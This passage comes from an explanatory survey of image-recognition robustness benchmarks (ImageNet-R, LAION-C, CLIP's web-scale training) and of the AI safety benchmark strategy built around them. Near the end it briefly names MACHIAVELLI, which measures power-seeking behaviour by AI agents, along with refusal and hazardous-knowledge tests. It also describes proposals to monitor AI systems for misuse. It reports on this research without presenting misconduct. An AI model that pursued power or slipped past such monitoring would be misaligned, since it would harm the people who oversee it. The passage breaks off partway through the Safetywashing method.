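Training on far more data was the main exception, but it did not help consistently. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the trend on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

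### Paintings, toys and embroidery

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. They include paintings, cartoons, sculptures, tattoos, origami, embroidery, plush toys and video game graphics. ImageNet's builders had told their annotators to avoid drawings and paintings, so a network trained on ImageNet has seen few such images. In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues guessed that errors on abstract depictions would be harder to fix than errors on filtered photos, and ImageNet-R made it possible to check this with thousands of images.

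Hendrycks and colleagues collected most of the images from Flickr by searching for class names combined with kinds of rendition, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers selected the images that showed the right object, using a version of the ImageNetV2 interface, and graduate students then checked their selections. Unlike ImageNet-A, the set was not filtered using a model's errors, so it has no built-in bias against ResNet-50.

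The table compares error on ImageNet-R with error on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes:

| Network or training method | Ordinary error | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| Stylized images | 8.9% | 58.5% |
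| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152 (larger network) | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Pretraining on about ten times as much data lowered error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points, and error on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by almost as much. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ImageNet-R error by 10.7 points and left error on the ordinary photographs about the same. Both methods distort ordinary ImageNet photographs, and neither trains on paintings or toys, so this was a clear case of synthetic training helping with images that nobody had altered.

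Taori and colleagues confirmed this with their own measure. DeepAugment combined with AugMix was 10.2 points above the trend on ImageNet-R with a ResNet-50 and 11.2 points above with a ResNeXt-101, so higher ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain. They also found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had little or no effective robustness on ImageNet-R, in line with the small gain in the table. Some models trained on much larger web collections did better than DeepAugment, but those collections may have contained renditions.

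Across all the models with a robustness method or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-R was only 0.35. It rose to 0.76 when Taori and colleagues included only robustness methods other than adversarial training, a group that includes data augmentation. Adversarial training and larger datasets affect the two tests so differently that they hide a fairly strong relationship among the remaining methods. The 0.76 figure is more relevant to a researcher choosing between augmentation methods.

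The benefit did not extend to every natural shift. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, DeepAugment had no effective robustness at all.

Adversarial training again shows why one measure is not enough. In the table, it has the smallest gap between the two errors, but its ImageNet-R error is higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's. However, one adversarially trained model in Taori and colleagues' collection, which also had layers for removing noise from its features, was 22.7 points above the trend and 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the ordinary version of the same network.

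### The texture-bias hypothesis

ImageNet-R also provided a test of one explanation for why networks fail. People recognize a cat mainly by its outline. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed that convolutional networks depend more on surface patterns such as fur. They used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, then compared how people and networks classified the images. When they gave a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin, a ResNet-50's top prediction was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

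They then trained the same kind of network on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which style transfer replaces the original textures. Texture no longer helped the network identify the class, so it learned to rely on shape.

Many renditions have the same conflict between shape and texture. An embroidered goldfish has the outline of a fish and the texture of thread. If texture bias is a major cause of failure, networks should do badly on such images, and training that makes texture an unreliable cue should help. Both predictions were correct. ResNet-50's error was eight times as high on ImageNet-R as on ordinary photographs, and training on stylized images lowered the ImageNet-R error by 5.4 percentage points.

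The results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. AugMix did about as well as training on stylized images, although it wasn't designed to make networks ignore texture. Renditions also differ from photographs in color and fine outlines, and cartoons often change an object's proportions.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the original experiment because it forces a choice between two conflicting cues. A network that picks the elephant might still use shape well when no other cue conflicts with it. They instead removed shape, texture or color information from images and measured how much each removal reduced the performance of people and networks. They found that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts of an object, and that newer architectures and training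 methods reduce this dependence considerably.

That finding could also explain the errors on ImageNet-R, since a sketch or a plush toy often changes the small outlines of an animal's eyes and paws while keeping its overall form. The high error rates are still good evidence that networks trained in the ordinary way depend on details that renditions lack, but it is less clear than it seemed in 2020 which details matter most.

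### Real Blurry Images

ImageNet-C relies on the assumption that computer-generated damage is a reasonable substitute for real damage. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this for blur by collecting 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from ImageNet classes and comparing error on them with average error on ImageNet-C's four types of blur.

| Network or training method | ImageNet-C blurs | Real Blurry Images |
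|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| Stylized images | 61% | 56.7% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 59% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-152 (larger network) | 58% | 54.3% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The two rankings are nearly the same. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix comes first on both, and adversarial training comes last. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that performance on ImageNet-C's simulated blurs tracks performance on real blur, which is direct evidence against a general claim that synthetic tests don't predict natural robustness.

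The sizes of the gains agree less well. The best method lowered error by 20 points on simulated blur and by 7 on real blur, and AugMix's gain shrank from 11 points to 4.3. A developer could use the ImageNet-C blurs to choose a training method, but would see a smaller improvement in practice. With only 1,000 photographs, the differences of less than a point in the middle of the table mean very little.

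Blur is one of the easier corruptions to check this way, because blurry photographs are common and the simulation copies what a camera does. The experiment doesn't show whether ImageNet-C's fog, frost or elastic transformation matches anything real as closely.

### Foreign storefronts and partly hidden clothes

Two other test sets in the same paper gave results much less favorable to data augmentation. In one, StreetView StoreFronts, the classifier has to name the type of business shown in a Google Street View photograph. Each photograph comes with its location, year and camera type, so Hendrycks and colleagues could change one of these at a time. They trained networks on recent photographs from the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on older photographs, photographs from an older camera system, and photographs from France.

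The year and the camera made little difference. But a ResNet-50's error roughly doubled on French storefronts, from 27.2% to 56.7%, and none of the training methods tested helped much. This isn't very surprising, because blurring or recoloring a photograph of an American bakery doesn't show the network what a French one looks like, with its different design and the different words on its sign.

DeepFashion Remixed tests whether a network can name all the kinds of clothing in a photograph. In the training images, the garments are medium-sized, partly hidden, seen from the front and not zoomed in. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these conditions. Networks are scored by mean average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve for each kind of clothing, averaged over all kinds, with higher scores being better.

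A ResNet-50 scored 77.6% on images like its training data (its ordinary score) and averaged 55.1% over the eight test sets. It did worst on small garments, at 39.4%, and on heavily hidden ones, at 41.2%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised both the average, to 58.3%, and the ordinary score by 3.2 points. No method improved results by much more than expected from its ordinary score. Taori and colleagues' general warning was therefore correct on this test, since the apparent gains in robustness were gains in ordinary performance.

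Hendrycks and colleagues summarize their results in a table that they describe as highly simplified. A dash means that they give no evidence that the method helped:

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | helped | helped | helped | – | – |
| Self-attention | helped | helped | – | – | – |
| Varied data augmentation | helped | helped | helped | – | – |
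| Pretraining | helped | helped | – | – | – |

Self-attention here means extra layers that let a network weight some parts of its features more than others. The ImageNet-R entry for pretraining is based on models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and it would be different for models trained on much larger web collections.

The table shows that varied data augmentation helped when noise, blur or an artist's style changed the surface of the image. It didn't help when the objects looked different, as in the images from France, or when part of the object was missing. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method they tested improves robustness consistently, and that researchers should test on several kinds of shift at once.

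### Who was right

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "natural", which is applied to ImageNetV2, a painting of a goldfish and an image of a French bakery. These have little in common except that nobody edited the image file to make a test. Taori and colleagues were right that a better score on corruptions does not imply a better score on unmodified photographs, and their results for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet hold even for DeepAugment. But synthetic training can help with some natural shifts, as Hendrycks and colleagues argued. Their strongest example shows more than 10 points of effective robustness, the measure Taori and colleagues used.

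Neither group quite held an extreme position. Taori and colleagues wrote that there is "often" little or no transfer, and said they did not want their paper to discourage research on corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues published the unfavorable storefront and clothing results alongside the favorable ones. The broad claim that progress on synthetic tests is no guide to performance on natural shifts proved wrong.

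Later work strengthened the case for controlling for ordinary accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy under shift closely follows ordinary accuracy for a wide range of models, on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite photographs, and camera-trap pictures of wild animals. The trend was much the same whatever the architecture, training set size or length of training. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier papers introducing new benchmarks had already reported such linear trends. When the trend is this strong, a new method's higher score under shift may simply reflect higher ordinary accuracy, so researchers should check for that before looking for another explanation.

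But Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations on some CIFAR-10-C corruptions and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Where the standard models are widely scattered, the prediction $\beta$ is unreliable, and so is any effective robustness calculated from it.

The correlation can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data contains both wrong labels and nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the class. To fit a wrong label, a model may have to use a nuisance feature, such as a mark in the corner of one photograph. This does little harm while the feature rarely varies in the ordinary test data, but if it varies more after the shift, the model's dependence on it causes errors. Models that fit the training data more closely can then have higher ordinary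 accuracy and lower accuracy under the shift. These conditions don't always produce a reversal, since ImageNet has many wrong labels and still shows a strong trend on ImageNetV2. But researchers can't assume that the trend will hold on a new dataset.

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) measures how well ordinary accuracy predicts the ranking of 3,000 vision transformer designs on eight shifted datasets, including ImageNet-C. It warns that ordinary accuracy may be a poor guide for choosing among them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Miller and colleagues. A trend from AlexNet to the best network of 2021 can be very clear even if it is little help in predicting which of two similar transformers is more robust.

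*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether one robustness test predicts another for language models. It compares scores on several unfamiliar datasets at different points in a model's training. Before correlating scores on two datasets, it removes the part of each score that ordinary performance predicts, much as Taori and colleagues did with effective robustness. It finds no general pattern. A gain on one unfamiliar dataset can go with a gain or a loss on another, depending heavily on the language model tested.

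## How the benchmarks were adopted, and what web-scale training did to the scores

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R began as tests for robustness researchers, but developers of general vision models soon used them too. When Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, they reported its accuracy on both sets and on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) included both sets in a list of five "popular distribution shifts" in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

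ImageNet-C had a similar position among tests that use altered images. Li and colleagues, who built LAION-C to replace it for newer models, write that it has "long stood as the de facto standard". Other researchers made medical, 3D and object-detection versions of it, which is further evidence of its influence. In a March 2026 list, Paper Digest, a website that ranks papers automatically, placed *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* sixth among the most influential papers from the 2019 conference where it appeared. The ranking is weak evidence because the list gives no citation count to support it.

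### A billion Instagram images

The first sign that much larger datasets would raise the scores came in 2019. Facebook AI had released ResNeXt networks pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, with users' hashtags as labels, and then trained on ImageNet. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) found that the networks' gains on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and ImageNet-A were far larger than their gains on ordinary ImageNet photographs. He suggested that the robustness sets had become the more useful measures of progress.

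The networks had not become robust in every sense. Their limited resistance to adversarial attacks fell quickly as the attack took more steps. They relied on shape more than comparable ImageNet-trained networks did, but still depended on texture much more than people do.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the Instagram pretraining cut a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. This 33-point reduction was about three times what DeepAugment and AugMix together achieved on a ResNet-50. But they doubted that ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network. They couldn't tell without seeing the training images, but Instagram has plenty of artwork, and they had no reason to believe that Facebook had removed it.

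They contrasted this result with pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which largely leaves out artwork and had hardly helped. The comparison suggests that the artwork explains the difference but doesn't prove it, because the Instagram collection was also about 70 times larger.

Distribution shift depends on the training data as well as the test data. A painting of a goldfish is unusual for a network trained only on ImageNet, but a network trained on Instagram may have had thousands of similar pictures in its training data, so the same ImageNet-R score can mean different things for the two networks.

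### CLIP against a ResNet of equal accuracy

CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. It has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of features. For a batch of $N$ image–text pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the features of image $i$ and text $j$. Training lowers the loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

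where $\tau$ is a temperature. This is the usual softmax loss with the batch's texts in place of classes, so CLIP learns to pick the text that belongs to each image. A second term trains it to pick the right image for each text. Researchers call this a contrastive loss.

With a written description of each class, CLIP can then classify ImageNet photographs without training on any of their labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the page that announced the model, compares a large version with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

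| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |

CLIP and the ResNet are equally accurate on ImageNet, so ordinary accuracy can't explain the 51-point gap between them on ImageNet-R. CLIP also lost half as much accuracy as the ResNet on ImageNetV2, where DeepAugment had shown no effective robustness.

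CLIP scored 77.2% on ImageNet-A, while a ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, despite being about 2 points more accurate than CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Part of the gap exists because ImageNet-A is biased against networks like ResNet-50, so ImageNet-R gives a fairer comparison.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that most of CLIP's robustness improvement is on natural distribution shifts, and that on other tests CLIP generally fails to beat the corresponding standard models. Fine-tuning can also reduce CLIP's advantage. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that a pretrained model's effective robustness declines almost continuously during fine-tuning for a specific task.

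### The images mattered more than the captions

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that the source of its robustness was unclear. Fang and colleagues considered five candidates:

- the size of the training set
- the kinds of images in it
- learning from text instead of class labels
- using written descriptions at test time
- the contrastive loss

They ruled out size from earlier experiments, in which training on a random part of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

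To test the effect of text, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural captions. Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images. For 94% of these, the text included the class name. They then trained a CLIP model on the images and text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the images and labels. Both models followed the same trend between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift, so learning from captions added little or no robustness.

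In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained an image network without a language network on YFCC-15M, a CLIP-style dataset of 15 million captioned Flickr images. They first trained it on the images alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used the matches as labels to fine-tune the network as an ordinary classifier. The resulting classifier was about as accurate as a model trained with CLIP's method.

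They conclude that the training images determine CLIP's robustness almost entirely. On this account, captions help indirectly by letting developers train on a much more varied collection of images, since nobody has to sort them into a fixed list of classes.

However, the experiments were small. The best model trained on the recovered captions got 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with CLIP's 76.2% and 88.9%. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out that this work was done at low accuracy, and still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. Even if Fang and colleagues are right that the training images are the cause, that doesn't explain why those images help. A web collection might help because its photographs are more varied, or because it contains pictures much like those in the test.

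### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images with text. They measured how alike two images are by comparing their features in a CLIP model, which takes account of both content and style. For a test image $t$ and a training set $D$, the similarity of the closest match is

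$$s(t, D) = \max_{x\in D}\, \text{sim}(t, x)$$

The similarity between a test image and its closest match in the training set predicted accuracy well. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes, CLIP got 35% of the sketches right when that similarity was 0.38, and up to 69% when the training set contained a near copy.

A correlation like this could arise because common, easy pictures have more close matches, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP again without the closest matches. They used a deduplicated version of LAION with 199 million images and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photograph was. By this measure, the test images were then no more familiar to CLIP than to a network trained on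 ImageNet.

Removing the near copies of ImageNet-R images took out 5.7 million training images, about 3% of the collection, and lowered CLIP's accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. For ImageNet-A, it took out 139,000 images, and accuracy fell from 23.3% to 23.0%. The largest drop was on ImageNet-Sketch, from 50.2% to 44.8%, but a network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images would be expected to score about 14%. Near copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

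These models failed on most of ImageNet-A's photographs because they were much smaller than the CLIP version that scored 77.2% on that benchmark. They already scored high on ImageNet-R's renditions.

The experiment also left a lot of artwork in the training data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the method deleted very similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and horses. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had not measured performance on a truly unfamiliar style. Doing that would require a classifier that could find every sketch or painting in the collection.

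### Training without renditions

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it kept fine texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds high enough that about 98% of the images accepted into each group belonged there.

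By this strict count, at least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. In the collection from the 2023 experiment, at least 6.4% were still renditions after the closest matches were removed.

The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with two other models trained on the same number of images. One used the same collection with 13 million of the natural images replaced by renditions, and the other used a random selection from LAION. The table gives average accuracy on natural tests, which include ImageNet-A, and on rendition tests, which include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

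| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million swapped for renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

The model trained only on natural images was little more than half as accurate on renditions as the one trained on a random selection of images. The rendition tests, especially ImageNet-R, also contain some natural images. After the researchers removed these, the model trained on natural images got 17.8% and the one trained on the random selection got 39.6%.

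The model in the middle row of the table was trained on the same natural collection with only renditions added, and it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. This suggests that most of the loss came from removing renditions, even though the strict thresholds also excluded millions of ambiguous images, such as collages, and may have made the natural collection less varied than LAION in other ways.

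Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that this directly challenges their 2023 conclusion, and describe robustness from web-scale training as an "illusion". But the two results are more compatible than that suggests. The first experiment showed that CLIP can recognize a sketch of a dog without having seen a near copy of it, and the second showed that it must have seen plenty of sketches or other artwork. Learning what sketches look like from sketches of cats and applying that to dogs is a real ability, though a more limited one than recognizing objects in an entirely new style.

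"Illusion" also fits ImageNet-R much better than ImageNet-A. On a group of natural tests (ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet), the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as ordinary LAION models, so exposure to artwork can't explain CLIP's advantage there. Something about the web's natural images seems to help, but neither experiment showed what it is.

The largest collection in the 2024 experiment was about a seventh the size of CLIP's original training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger collections, because the relative loss from excluding renditions stayed about the same as the collections grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

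### LAION-C: distortions the web does not contain

ImageNet-C has the same problem as ImageNet-R. Blur, noise and JPEG damage are common online, and Li and colleagues easily found LAION images with damage like ImageNet-C's by searching for the names of the corruptions. LAION-C replaces these with six distortions, each at five strengths, that are so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

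- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of a similar color.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its color channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image with short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

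The images come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues grouped 285 of its classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and fruit, so that people could take the same test. Each broad class has 273 photographs, and the distorted versions total about 131,000 images.

To check that LAION-C's images were less familiar than ImageNet-C's, the researchers used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of two image collections' features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also cite models' lower accuracy on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar, and they had chosen the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

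The distortions leave enough information to recognize most of the objects. After Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on images with the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. Training on the test distortions defeats the purpose of the benchmark, and they did it only to show that the task was possible.

For the human comparison, 19 students viewed distorted images in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table shows accuracy averaged over all strengths:

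| Observer or model | All six distortions | Mosaic | Glitched | Luminance checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 53.1% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 84.4% |
| CLIP ViT-H, trained on LAION | 57.3% | 45.2% | 69.8% | 88.2% |
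| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 97.2% |

EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, did best overall. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% for the "best person" must combine several people's results. People still did best on mosaics and, narrowly, on glitched images. The models' lead comes mainly from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object.

Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognize covered objects partly from the background. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, but a strip of water at the edge may be enough to suggest a boat. They also found that models and people tended to make mistakes on different images, so outscoring people is poor evidence that a model recognizes objects the way people do.

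They also suggest that the models may have succeeded with covered objects because some of them, including the EVA family, were trained to fill in hidden parts of images. If so, LAION-C has a milder form of the problem that Mintun and colleagues found with ImageNet-C, where training images resembled the test corruptions. A training method that hides parts of images can create a similar resemblance even if the web contains no photographs covered in stickers.

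The general multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than the best specialized vision models. Both date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how the multimodal models of 2026 would perform.

### When a test is saturated

Li and colleagues describe scores on ImageNet-C and similar sets as saturating, meaning the tests no longer separate good models well. They compared nine models pretrained on a LAION collection of about 2 billion images. The standard deviation of the models' scores was about 27 points on the LAION-C test and averaged about 10 points across other common robustness tests.

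The models still make many mistakes on ImageNet-C, even though the spread in their scores is small. Average accuracy across the models in the study was around 60% or higher. ImageNet-C scores also still help to rank models. For 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C was 0.66 by Kendall's measure. Ignoring ties, this means two models chosen at random would be in the same order on both tests about 83% of the time.

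Whether a high ImageNet-R score means the problem is solved depends on what a developer needs. A museum that wants to label its paintings only needs the model to recognize them, even if the model learned to do so from other paintings. The score is much less informative for a carmaker that wants to know how a model will handle something missing from its training data. For the carmaker, CLIP's average of 22% on rendition tests when trained only on natural images is more relevant than its 88.9% on ImageNet-R.

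High scores on ImageNet-A are harder to interpret for a different reason, which is that some of its labels are wrong. These errors make gains beyond about 90% hard to trust, and CLIP was already approaching that level in 2021 with 77.2%.

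## From robustness tests to a strategy of building benchmarks

In 2021, Hendrycks placed his work on robustness and unfamiliar inputs inside a wider program of AI safety research. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, set out four problems for machine learning (ML) researchers:

- **Robustness:** withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks.
- **Monitoring:** detecting unfamiliar inputs, misuse and hidden abilities.
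- **Alignment:** building systems that pursue human values, which are hard to specify.
- **Systemic safety:** using ML to reduce surrounding dangers, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions.

Two of the authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They and their co-authors present the new list as a revised and expanded version of the 2016 list.

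### Where the early tests fit

The paper explicitly connects the early tests to the safety agenda. It cites ImageNet-C and the ImageNet-R paper as existing robustness benchmarks, and the softmax baseline as an example of research on anomaly detection, the paper's term for flagging unusual inputs.

But the authors wanted much harder robustness tests than these, with extreme and unusual shifts, including some that are difficult even for people. One of their examples is a stop sign, which may be tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED panel. A driver should ignore the sign if it is printed on a shirt or if a traffic officer is holding it upside down. ImageNet-C's fog and blur change only how an object looks, but a self-driving car also has to determine whether a stop sign applies to it.

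They also doubted that more data would be enough, because models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still failed in rare situations on the road. CLIP's score of 88.9% on ImageNet-R in the same year is compatible with those failures, since the web has a lot of artwork but may have very few pictures of upside-down stop signs.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives anomaly detection a much larger role than it had in 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted a warning that a classifier might be wrong. It compares future AI systems to nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where operators need early warning of hazards. It also proposes using detectors to catch people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons research. Existing detectors were far from ready for this, since, according to the paper, those for large images still could not reliably flag random noise as unfamiliar.

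### The strategy in *Pragmatic AI Safety*

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* doesn't discuss existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) in any detail. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 sequence of forum posts written with Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the subject. The fifth post in the sequence covers many of the same problems and argues that each one matters for existential risk.

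Hendrycks and Woodside describe an approach that some of them had been developing in academia "over the past several years". They want safety researchers to break distant goals into small problems with measurable progress, as the ML field does, and to avoid making AI more capable in the name of safety. They also want more attention to incentives, institutions and safety culture.

They do not name ImageNet-C or the softmax baseline as products of this approach when they introduce it, so that link is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because Hendrycks spent much of those years on such tests. He says he went into AI to reduce existential risk and turned to safety-relevant research after about a week of work on general capabilities. He gave this account years later, but the softmax baseline paper did cite *Concrete Problems* in its opening lines.

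Hendrycks and Woodside also explain why someone concerned about the long term might build datasets instead of methods. A breakthrough can make most existing methods obsolete, as AlexNet did in computer vision. They argue that a person who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could have built a dataset that was still useful in 2022, but could hardly have invented a technique that stayed useful that long.

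The early benchmarks partly support this argument. ImageNet-A was designed to be difficult for ResNet-50, and researchers were still using it when vision transformers and CLIP arrived. ImageNet-R also remained in use, but it no longer tested networks on unfamiliar styles once they were trained on web-scale data.

### Rules for building a benchmark

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Woodside helped Hendrycks draft in 2022, opens with "Metrics drive the ML field." It argues that anyone who wants to influence the field should define the measures of progress. It describes a benchmark's success as the product of many factors, so one serious weakness can prevent the benchmark from having any impact. Even an important test may fail if it is too expensive to run or too awkward to use. Researchers also tend to choose benchmarks that others already use, so popular benchmarks become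 more popular.

A note about the authors credits Hendrycks with ImageNet-C and the main baseline for OOD detection. The guide does not say that its rules came from those projects, so any influence is again an inference. Many of the rules do match what the early tests did, but there are exceptions:

| Rule in the guide | What the early tests did |
|---|---|
| Make the test easy and cheap to use | ImageNet-C came as finished image files, and the softmax baseline worked with existing classifiers |
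| Start with low scores and leave out what models can already do | Filtering left an ordinary ResNet-50 with about 2% on ImageNet-A |
| Include a simple baseline and a better method | The 2016 paper had the abnormality module, and the ImageNet-R paper had DeepAugment |
| Report one overall number | ImageNet-C averaged 75 conditions into one score, but the softmax baseline had no overall score |
| Use a standard metric | ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R used accuracy or error, but ImageNet-C introduced mCE |
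| Give a floor, a ceiling and human performance | The 2016 paper printed the guessing levels, but the ImageNet-C paper tested no people |
| Avoid changing the test | ImageNet-C's images were fixed, but the 2016 paper left the choice of data open |
| Make the test hard to game | ImageNet-C discouraged training on its corruptions |

The guide also recommends making a test large enough to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which usually takes at least a few thousand examples. When two classifiers take the same test, only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. If these make up a share $d$ of the $n$ images, and the scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about

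$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If $d$ is 10%, the standard error on ImageNet-A's 7,500 images is 0.37 percentage points, so a one-point improvement is unlikely to be luck. On the 1,000 photographs of Real Blurry Images, the standard error is one point, so the same improvement could easily be luck.

Another rule is to include many sources of variation, and the guide warns that computer-generated data may have fewer than it seems to. ImageNet-C gives every foggy image its own random cloud, but by the guide's reasoning this adds only one kind of variation. Most of ImageNet-C's variety comes from its 15 types of corruption. The guide recommends internet data, which comes from many different processes, over computer-generated data, and Hendrycks and his co-authors used web images for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. This may have been a lesson from ImageNet-C, but the guide does not say so.

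The Center for AI Safety also encouraged others to build benchmarks through SafeBench, a prize for benchmark ideas. Its own researchers built MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behavior in text games; HarmBench, which tests whether language models refuse harmful requests; and WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

### Testing the safety benchmarks themselves

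A benchmark strategy can fail if better scores come mainly from general improvements in AI. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied how often this happens. They use the term to mean presenting general improvements as safety progress. Hendrycks contributed the paper's idea and made the main decisions about its framing.

For language models, they followed these steps:

1. Test a set of models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
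2. Rescale the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This gives a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighting of the benchmarks that spreads the models out the most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \mathrm{Var}(Bw)$$

4. Multiply each model's scores by these weights and add them up. The result, $Bv$, gives one capability score per model.
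5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the same models' scores on a safety benchmark.

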